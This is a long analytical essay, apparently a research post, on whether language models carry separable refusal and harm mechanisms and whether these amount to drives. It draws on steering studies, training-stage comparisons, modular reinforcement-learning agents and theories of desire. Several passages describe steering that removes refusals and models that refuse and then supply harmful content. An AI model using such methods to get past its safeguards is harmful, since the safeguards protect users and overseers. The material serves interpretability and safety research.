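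The model's mistakes help distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases it accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's representations of accepted harmful instructions lay closer to those of other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of other accepted instructions at the end of the prompt. Refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine of only about 0.1.

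Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that their effects differed. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a user who wants to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

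A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether answering "No" counts as a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by triggering words with a refusing sense, and that it is unclear whether models have a higher-level concept of declining. Another example in the slides supports this reading. When the user wanted to make a bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", as if the request had become harmless. The refusal direction seems to push towards "No" whatever the request, so the unchanged answer about the cake doesn't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same. The test gives better evidence about the harmfulness direction, which pushed the answer the other way.

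Replication of that part has been mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test, in which steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering reversed 23% of replies, but none in a stricter version of the test that controlled the steering strength and compared the harm direction with a random one.

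The position at which a reading is taken can also mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) doesn't use the harm direction as a comparison for refusal, because the token that ended the instruction explained the harm readings in 71 of its 75 training runs. If the harmful instructions in a dataset tend to end differently from the harmless ones, a reading taken at the last token may partly reflect punctuation or wording.

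The harm signal does seem to carry useful information, however. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on persuasive harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. The detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. They also found that further training a model to accept harmful instructions left its harm signal largely unchanged.

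A feature-conditioned sub-policy must detect a feature and respond to it consistently. These models can evidently detect something close to harm, but they sometimes comply when the harm signal is high and refuse when it is low. Refusal must therefore depend partly on other cues. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk while the refusal direction is more uniform, as one would expect if several detectors fed one shared response. Moving the harm and refusal signals independently doesn't show that safety and helpfulness have separable mechanisms. That would require changing refusals without making ordinary answers worse.

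### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson mainly studied OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can see when a direction first appears. The study compared a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, measured at the end of pretraining, with the refusal direction in the finished chat model. The two directions were about 81 degrees apart (cosine 0.155).

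The relationship is weak but stronger than chance. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and 95% of random directions with realistic statistics stayed below 0.070. The cosine also barely changed over the last part of pretraining, so the early direction wasn't gradually turning into the later one. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore comes mostly from training after pretraining.

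The model's representation of moral content developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson derived it from three datasets of moral and neutral text, taking one direction from each. The representation had settled almost completely by the end of pretraining. Supervised training then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and it hardly moved during the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed.

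Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal responds to using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The experiment copied part of the network's activity from one request to the other and measured how far this moved the refusal signal, as a share of the effect of copying all the activity. It did the same for a signal that precedes the model's moral judgements.

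Copying one moral direction had almost no effect on the moral judgement signal or the refusal signal. Copying 16 directions gave a share of 0.66 for moral judgement but only 0.24 for refusal, and the refusal share stopped rising after three directions. Copying a single harm direction gave a refusal share of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal responds to harm and depends little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

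The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A share of 0.33 leaves two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained by the harm direction. With only 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between moral judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of requests at the highest level of harmful intent, so the experiment measured movements in an internal signal more than changes in what the model did.

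Other model families gave different results:

| Model | Refusal, moral directions copied | Refusal, harm direction copied | Moral judgement, moral directions copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

In Llama, refusal depends on moral content about as much as moral judgement does. Qwen's refusals depend on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether they depend on moral content as much as its moral judgements do. The evidence for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, is only correlational. Its refusal direction resembles the harm direction (cosine 0.49) more than the rest of the moral content (0.13). The models differ in data, size and training methods, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results.

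Reblitz-Richardson also intervened on the refusal direction and checked what else changed. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements differed by only two points. In Llama, that accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while comparable interventions on random directions left it near 75%. OLMo-3 is therefore the better candidate for having a separable mechanism. However, moral judgement is a narrow proxy for helpfulness, and a proper test would also measure the quality of ordinary answers.

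Many parts of a model can contribute to a mechanism that is simple when described as a direction. In OLMo-3, the most influential attention head accounted for about 12% of the measured effect on the refusal signal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of what the network wrote to that signal. OLMo-3 therefore probably has no single small component that contains the safety reward.

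### Refusal and persona

Refusal can also depend on signals unrelated to the content of a request. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a direction in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B linked to a compliant persona, meaning a general tendency to go along with the user. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, so the two are mostly distinct, and a push along one does not simply cancel the other.

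Steering towards compliance still sharply reduced refusals in both models. When Zhong and Li undid the persona change in a narrow range of later layers, refusals returned to about their original rate, but the same operation with a random direction did not have this effect. They conclude that the network still computes that a request should be refused, and that the persona affects whether it does refuse. However, the drop in refusals overstates the rise in compliance, because 56% of Llama's responses under steering were degenerate, such as incoherent text.

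This complicates the search for a safety component. A tendency to go along with users is a plausible result of helpfulness training, though Zhong and Li did not trace where it came from. If it does come from helpfulness training, changing a helpfulness mechanism could change refusals even when the refusal direction stays intact. The helpfulness and safety components would then interact inside the policy, and an experimenter who altered only the refusal direction could miss this. Finding a refusal direction in a policy is also not enough to predict when the policy will refuse.

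### Refusals learned from examples

None of these studies shows that a safety reward created the refusal mechanism. Developers usually train a model on example conversations before reinforcement learning, and the examples often include refusals. The model could learn to refuse by imitating them, and a later safety reward might only preserve or adjust that behavior.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used 60 harmful prompts to examine the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, at each released stage of training. The pretrained model seldom refused. After supervised training on examples, the model refused nearly all of the prompts and already had a direction that influenced its refusals. The directions at later stages, which included preference training and reinforcement learning, closely matched the one in the finished model.

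Labunets also examined how training on an example refusal would change the network. Learning to begin a response with the first word of a refusal shifts the network's activity, and in a middle layer the main direction of that shift had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Imitation can therefore produce much of the direction without any safety score. The refusal direction influenced behaviour more after the later training stages than straight after supervised training, so those stages may have added something. However, the stages differ in data and method, as Labunets notes, so comparing them doesn't isolate what each one contributed.

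Models that behave similarly after supervised training can also differ in ways that matter later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed six versions of a model, each trained on different data near the end of pretraining. After supervised training, their refusal rates were within a few points of each other. The same preference-training recipe then widened the differences between them, and the version with safety data in late pretraining refused harmful requests most consistently. A developer who compared only the finished models might attribute to preference training a difference that began in pretraining.

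The same caution applies to every refusal mechanism described above. A study can show that a policy contains a sub-policy or separable mechanism without showing where it came from, and none of these studies included a matching policy trained without the safety score.

### The missing controlled comparison

The most direct experiment would train three policies on the same helpfulness and safety scores, combining the scores with a sum for one, a gate for another and a changing multiplier for the third, and then compare the policies' internal mechanisms. No study discussed here does this, and there may not be one yet. Comparisons of the methods have mostly measured behaviour, and studies of internal mechanisms have mostly used finished models whose training differed in many ways.

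Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B each in three ways: ordinary supervised training, supervised training on examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. They left out reinforcement learning on freshly sampled responses because its changing data would have confounded the comparison.

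In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The training method can therefore affect how a policy represents refusal, although some of the apparent effect could come from differences in the training data. The supervised runs used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO, which needed paired responses, used 11,179 prompts matched from a safety dataset.

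Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether steering towards refusal damaged general knowledge, which they measured with 200 multiple-choice questions. This is close to the test for a separable mechanism. The results for Llama were:

| Training method | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 31.5% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
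| ORPO | 28.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Steering hardly changed Gemma's accuracy, whichever training method was used. After ordinary supervised training, for example, it stayed between 53% and 55%. Qwen's accuracy held up under steering in some layers and collapsed under steering in others. How well safety separates from general ability therefore seems to depend on the pretrained model at least as much as on the training method. However, steering of the same strength may simply disturb one network more than another, and the tests tried only a few directions and layers.

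A comparison of sums, gates and multipliers would need tighter controls than this. All the policies should start from the same model, which should have learned to follow instructions without seeing example refusals, so that supervised training can't have already created the mechanism. They should be trained on the same prompts with the same two fixed reward models, and the KL penalty should be equally strong relative to the reward. Comparing each policy with one trained on helpfulness alone would show what the safety score added under each method.

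The experimenter could train with the changing multiplier first, then fix the sum's weight at the value where the multiplier settled. The two methods would then have the same ideal policy, so any lasting difference between them would have to come from how the weight changed during training or from how far training had progressed. The experimenter could also adjust the gate's threshold until its policy was about as safe overall as the other two. Otherwise, a difference inside the networks might only mean that one policy had learned to behave more safely than another.

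The tests should include matched harmful and harmless requests on topics absent from training. The experimenter should also look for a separable mechanism in each policy, using one set of prompts to find it and another to test it. If the helpfulness-only policy had the same mechanism, the safety score couldn't have created it.

The earlier calculations also predict that a policy trained on a gate like Llama 2's will depend heavily on cues that distinguish tagged prompts from untagged ones. On untagged prompts, it should ignore differences in safety above the threshold, unlike a policy trained on the sum. These differences should appear in behaviour whether or not the policies have separable mechanisms.

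Each method would also need several runs with different random seeds. Nguyen and colleagues found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance when they ran the same trained model twice under matched conditions, so small differences between single runs mean little. Five seeds for each of the three methods and five for helpfulness alone would make 20 training runs. Small models would be enough for a first attempt, but the result would need repeating on more than one model family because Llama and Gemma responded so differently to the same tests.

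## When a separable part of a policy counts as a drive

Even if the missing comparison found a part of a policy that controls only refusals, that would not be enough to show that the part is a drive. A word filter on a chatbot's output would pass the same test, since turning it off lets harmful text through and leaves ordinary answers as good as before, but nobody would say that the filter has a drive to prevent harm. A drive also has to last, carry over to new situations and compete with other drives, and it is easy to define each of these requirements too loosely.

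### What a drive has to do

Whether a push outlasts its trigger is a better test of a drive than whether the policy retains what it learned. A policy's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so everything it learns lasts in that sense, including the filter. Suppose the earlier agent finds a script due to publish customers' home addresses, and a manager sends it back to tidying files. If it checks on the script an hour later, something sustained the push in between. With a language model, that may be the text of its own warning, which is still in the conversation. Deleting the warning but leaving the script in place would show how much the later check depends on that text.

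The script is also a new kind of situation, because it involves no request to refuse. This is a harder test than a new topic, since a policy that refuses requests about poisons may well refuse requests about explosives, even if training never covered explosives.

A drive should also lead an agent to look for another way to its goal when one way is blocked. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. A refusal mechanism resembles the filings if it produces the same apology whatever happens next. If an agent with a drive towards safety emails a warning and gets an error message, it should try another route.

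Networks far smaller than a language model can combine a target with a learned way of reaching it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. They found 11 channels (groups of internal activations) that track where the cheese is, and they could change which goal the network pursued by altering a single activation, without retraining it. The network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese but pursued several goals depending on the context, so the number of drives in a policy needn't match the number of components in its reward.

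Finally, a drive should keep influencing the policy even when something stronger overrides it. The simulated agent in *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* has three subagents, each drawn to a different green circle, and a fourth that avoids a red one. Reaching a green circle satisfies its subagent for a while, so the agent keeps moving between circles. If the aversion to the red circle is strong enough, the agent never reaches the top green circle, but the subagent for that circle still exists. Removing the red circle should send the agent there without retraining. An agent without that subagent might have moved the same way until then, but removing the red circle would not change its behavior.

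### Conflict, trade-off and switch

A person can balance two aims in different ways. Someone who drives on the left in Britain and on the right in France has a switch between two habits, only one of which operates at a time. A buyer who will pay £5,000 for each extra square metre, whatever the flat, has a fixed trade-off between price and size, and can rank flats by a single number. A thirsty man who holds back from a well because the water may be foul has a conflict, since he still wants to drink while he refuses.

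The earlier example with harmful and harmless prompts includes a simple version of each. On harmful prompts, the shared design trained on the sum used two stored numbers, the separate design trained on the sum used only their total, and the separate design trained on the gate used only the safety score. The table shows how often each policy complies with a harmful request, before and after an experimenter sets one of the stored numbers to zero.

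| Policy | Arrangement | Intact | Without the helpfulness number | Without the safety number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared design, sum | Opposed pushes | 27% | 12% | 73% |
| Separate design, sum | Fixed trade-off | 27% | No such number | No such number |
| Separate design, gate | Switch | 12% | 12% | 50% |

The top two policies behave identically here, but only the first has two opposed pushes acting on the same request. Two stored numbers are far from being drives, but the same test would apply to larger parts. A conflict requires two parts that an experimenter can alter separately, and both must be active on the same occasion and favour different responses.

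An agent can have several needs without conflict between them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological agents have many goals, such as keeping their temperature and acidity within bounds, and that these are more like constraints to satisfy than quantities to maximise. But it concedes that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. If the importance of a need varies with the circumstances, the formula can take the circumstances as an input. So an agent that prioritises water in the desert and warmth in the snow may still have a single aim with a complicated definition.

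### Agents built with separate drives

Conflict is clearest in agents whose designers gave them separate drives. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, placed a simulated agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. The agent had an internal level for each resource, like blood sugar or hydration. Every level began at 0.5, had a target of 5 and dropped by 0.004 per step. Standing near one resource raised its level while the other three fell, so the agent had to keep moving between them.

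One study compared two designs with about 1.09 million parameters each. The monolithic agent was one network trained on a single combined reward. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need. All four took the agent's surroundings and all four internal levels as input, but each was rewarded only for its own need. Each network estimated the future reward, or Q-value, of every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest sum of the four Q-values.

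Suppose the food network assigns a value of 3 to moving left and 1 to moving right, and the water network assigns 0 and 4. The totals are 3 and 5, so the agent goes right, even though left scores 2 higher in the food network. If the agent drinks its fill and the water network's values fall to zero, it turns left at once. An experimenter could have read this preference for left off the food network while the agent was still going right. A single network that had learned only the totals of 3 and 5 would contain no record of the preference.

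Agents like these usually need to try random moves early in training, or they get stuck on the first decent strategy they find. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent improved with more random exploration. The modular agent needed hardly any, and with a single step it did at least as well as the best monolithic agents. The researchers attribute this to the network with the most influence leading the agent to places the other networks would not have, so a trip to the water also serves as exploration for the food network.

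They also tested adaptation by fixing one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered, halfway through a run of 30,000 steps. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady. Averaged over 50 runs, the monolithic agent's other levels were badly disturbed and showed no clear recovery.

This result says less about separate drives than it seems to, because the two agents had different rewards. The modular agent's reward for a need was the fall in d², where d is the distance from the target. The monolithic agent's reward was the fall in

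D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

When three levels are on target and the fourth is 2 away, correcting the fourth earns a reward of 4 under either rule. If one level is stuck at 20, it is 15 from its target, so D can't drop below 225. Correcting another level that is 2 away then earns the monolithic agent only about 0.036, while the modular agent's network for that need still earns 4. By the printed formula, the monolithic agent lost nearly all its incentive to keep its other levels on target. A fairer comparison would give the monolithic agent the sum of the four separate rewards.

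A later journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that the advantages held across various environments, including ones that changed over time. Modular agents also coped better with a growing number of conflicting needs. The paper attributes this partly to the built-in exploration and partly to a more efficient representation of the problem.

The modular agents have most of what a drive requires. Each network favors actions that serve its need until that need is met, learns routes to its resource, and still produces Q-values when the other networks outweigh it. There is less evidence that the networks carry over to new situations, only one unusual reading on a familiar grid. These drives were also designed in, so they show what separate drives look like and why they might be useful, but not that training on one combined reward produces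 them.

### When separate drives leave no trace in behaviour

Adding up the Q-values of several learners is an older idea. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each subagent its own reward and had a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest total Q-value. They showed that the agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if every subagent learns with Sarsa, but generally falls short if the subagents use Q-learning. Sarsa estimates each subagent's Q-values from the actions the whole agent takes, while Q-learning calculates them as if every later action will be the best one for that subagent's own reward.

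Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In room A it can take either 10 units of food or 10 of water. In room B it can take 6 of each, so room B is better, by 12 to 10. With Q-learning, the food learner values room A at 10, as if the agent will take the food, and the water learner values it at 10, as if the agent will take the water. The total is 20, so the agent picks room A and gets 10. With Sarsa, only the learner for the resource the agent actually takes values room A at 10. The other values it at 0, so the total is 10 and the agent picks room B.

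Multiplying a helpfulness policy and a safety policy token by token, as in the earlier example, goes wrong for the same reason.

The Sarsa result matters more for inheritance because it shows that an agent with several separate learners can behave exactly like an ideal single learner trained on the sum. If a language model had separate drives for helpfulness and safety, and its network combined them as well as this agent does, its answers might not reveal them. Consistent, well-balanced answers are therefore no evidence that a model has only one aim.

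### How one reward could produce several drives

Ordinary safety training doesn't route each reward to its own network, as Dulberg and colleagues did, but shard theory offers an account of how separate influences might form anyway. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is better understood by its effect on a network than as a description of what the network will aim at. If an agent gets reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. The agent may end up seeking rubbish without caring about reward.

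Turner and Quintin Pope applied this to people in their posts on shard theory. Tasting juice, for example, might leave a baby with a "juice shard" that favours plans for getting more. The baby may also have a shard for playing with adults, so it might waver between an interesting adult and the bottle. On this account, most shards concern things in the world, such as juice, rather than the sensation or the reward.

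Shard theory predicts that training a policy on helpfulness and safety would strengthen whatever the policy was computing when it scored well, rather than give it a copy of each component or one unified aim. On a request about poisons, the strengthened computation might be a guess about the user's intent, and on a request for medical advice, a habit of recommending a doctor. The safety score could then produce a dozen narrow influences. Each might be a feature-conditioned sub-policy, and some might be separable mechanisms, even if the policy had no drive towards safety as such.

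Some shards are supposed to become more like drives. A "be healthy" shard might steer a person away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets never becomes active, gets no further reward and gradually weakens. One contributor to the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* therefore doubted that an agent would remain a collection of shards for long, since a more agentic shard would eventually take control. Proponents of shard theory largely accept that this happens. However, shards have little opportunity to steer in this way during ordinary chat training, because the developer picks the prompts and the policy can't avoid any of them. They would have more opportunity in a model trained on long tasks, where it chooses what to look at next.

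Critics also complain that shard theory is hard to test, because it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Some see little in it beyond the familiar idea that networks learn a bundle of heuristics. The best evidence for it includes the results on the maze network, which pursued different goals in different contexts, but a maze is a very simple environment.

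The essay *shard theory is it true for humans* accepts that conditioning depends on context, much as shard theory says, but argues that the theory neglects top-down control. For example, someone reaching for a colleague's juice may stop when they remember whose it is. People also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others tell them, and comparatively few from their own rewards. This objection may be even stronger for language models, which may already have learned from their pretraining text to avoid harm.

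*Selection processes for subagents* collects rough conjectures about why training might favour separate parts. One concerns goals that come and go independently. If an animal always has to find food but only sometimes has to hide from predators, it may evolve two subsystems more easily than one circuit that handles both. Training on helpfulness and safety is similar because nearly every prompt tests helpfulness and only some test safety.

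If the conjecture is right, Safe RLHF's changing multiplier should lead to more separation than a fixed sum does. When the weight on safety changes, a policy that has learned to handle a thousand kinds of harmful request and stores only a total for each has to adjust a thousand totals. A policy with a shared safety part can adjust that part instead, and gradient descent would do this faster because every harmful prompt contributes to the same update. The effect could still be too small to notice in a real network, particularly if the weight soon settles.

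A reader of the post suggested a toy problem that shows when such a split stops working. The task is to find the median of two pooled groups of numbers. If every number in one group is far below those in the other, a network can find the largest of the low group and the smallest of the high group separately, then take the midpoint. The more the groups overlap, the more comparisons it has to make between them. Requests for poems and requests for nerve agents are like groups that lie far apart. The pyrotechnics question is like groups that overlap, because a good answer depends on helpfulness and safety together, and a policy with two separate parts may do worse on it.

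### Which of these marks a language model could show

These tests can be run on current models, which carry out long tasks with tools. The easiest one checks whether a push lasts after its trigger is gone. Its result may be the hardest to interpret, because an agent's memory is often a set of text files outside the network. If an agent returns to the address script only after reading a reminder in its notes, the persistence comes from the files rather than the network.

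Whether the behaviour carries over to new situations is more informative. A chat model is scored for safety on its replies to users, so raising an unrequested alarm in the middle of a filing job would go beyond what it practised in training. The comparison should again be a policy trained on helpfulness alone.

A language model can find means to an end when a user states the end. To test whether it also does this for safety without being asked, an experimenter could leave safety out of the instructions, block the model's first warning and see whether it looks for another channel. The experimenter would also have to convince the model that nobody will score the outcome, to rule out reward-seeking.

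Zhong and Li found that models steered towards a compliant persona still seemed to compute that they should refuse, which hints that a push can survive being overridden. Responses that refuse and then supply the harmful content anyway could be another sign, although a faulty cost model would also explain them. Finding that a policy under pressure picks the least harmful way of complying would not be enough, because a fixed trade-off would produce the same choice. The experimenter would have to weaken the push towards helpfulness inside the network and see the refusal return, then weaken the push towards safety and see the compliance become less careful.

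How the developer combines the scores affects what we could find in the policy. Llama 2's gate doesn't train the policy to weigh helpfulness against safety on tagged prompts, so a switch would be enough there. With a sum, two opposing pushes could at least be useful to the policy, though storing only the total would earn just as much reward.

### What theories of desire imply

How much of this a policy needs before it wants anything depends on what wanting is. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews the main theories of belief and desire and concludes that most of them allow some existing AI systems to have both. Its main example is a language agent, a language model inside a program that stores its observations, plans and goals as text. The designers of Smallville, a simulated town, gave one such agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all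 the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

On a dispositional theory, wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner fits this well. Its desire is a sentence in a file, so anyone can remove the desire by deleting the sentence. That makes it about as separable as a desire could be, but the agent didn't inherit it from a reward. A desire for safety that came from training would have to show in the agent's behavior without such a sentence in the file.

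A dispositional theory can also count too many things as desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, while seeing nothing good about the radio being on. If a disposition alone is enough for desire, he wants radios to be on, and a policy that apologizes whenever it detects a dangerous topic wants to avoid harm in the same thin sense. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such dispositions from genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, which would exclude habits and addictions. By that standard, the main test is whether the agent reasons about means to an end, and most of the refusal mechanisms found so far look more like Quinn's radio habit.

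Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. This makes desires hard to count. One interpreter might say that a policy wants to be useful and to prevent harm, while another might say that it wants one thing, usefulness minus twice the harm. Both interpretations predict the same answers, as they would for an agent built as Russell and Zimdars describe.

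An interpretationist could still have reason to attribute two desires to the policy rather than one. Suppose a developer trains it further on helpfulness alone, and it then complies more often but still favours the safer of two equally useful answers by the same margin. An interpreter who attributes two desires can say that one grew stronger, while an interpreter who attributes only one has to replace it with a new aim, such as usefulness minus harm. After several changes of this kind, two desires give the simpler account. Dennett would add that attributing desires has to explain the system better than describing it as an artefact does. For a policy that only refuses, saying that it has a filter for dangerous topics may explain just as much.

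According to representational theories, to want something is to have an internal state that represents it and causes behaviour in the right way. The harmfulness directions found in chat models come close to this, but a signal that a request is harmful works more like a belief than a desire. A con artist with no desire to prevent harm may need an equally accurate sense of what would hurt the victim. To count as a desire for safety on these theories, an internal state would have to represent an outcome, such as nobody getting hurt, and move the policy to bring that outcome about.

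Other theories tie desire to conscious experience. On one such theory, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. If language models can't feel pleasure, then on this theory they have no desires, whatever mechanisms they contain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from a sense of duty, and so from a moral desire, without feeling any pleasure.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), at first seems the best fit for reinforcement learning. Schroeder holds that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. When the brain registers that the thing has happened, it sends out a learning signal that strengthens whatever led up to it. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure too, but Schroeder defines them by their link to learning.

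Applied strictly, this would mean that a finished language model usually has no desires of its own, however stubbornly it protects people. The reward models determine what counts as a reward, and the developer usually sets them aside once training ends. After that, nothing the policy does changes its parameters. During training, the whole system of policy and reward models might be said to want helpfulness and safety, or perhaps only their combined score, since the learning signal contains nothing else. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents fit the criterion much better, because each need has its own learning signal and the agent keeps learning for as long as it runs.

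One could object that wanting doesn't require the ability to learn. A woman who could no longer learn from rewards would presumably still want her breakfast. A defender of Schroeder can answer that her brain still treats breakfast as a reward, even though the reward signal no longer produces learning. A finished policy has no obvious counterpart to that signal, unless training has given it an internal estimate of how well things are going for safety. Finding such an estimate would matter a great deal to whether the policy has a drive for safety on Schroeder's view, but very little on a dispositional one.

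The oldest argument for separate parts is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, and it doesn't depend on learning. Socrates argues that one thing can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A thirsty man who refuses to drink is both drawn to the water and held back from it, so his soul must have at least two parts. The qualifications allow for cases like a spinning top that stays in one place, which is both moving and at rest because its rim turns while its axis doesn't.

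Those qualifications make Plato's argument hard to apply to a policy. The argument needs two impulses active at once, which in a network means two opposed signals at the same token, each of which would change the output if the other weren't there. Complying with 27% of harmful requests doesn't mean a policy is pulled two ways on each one, any more than rolling a six means a die was pulled towards six. A response that refuses in one sentence and explains the method in the next does opposite things at different times. And a single evaluator can judge an answer good because it is useful and bad because it is dangerous without having two parts, just as a buyer can find a flat both large and expensive.

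Even then, the parts need not be in different places. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes the personas that emerge from a mind's processes from the substrate underneath them. Several personas can conflict within one unified substrate. Similarly, helpfulness and safety could be two drives in a policy even if they shared many neurons, as they did in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models.
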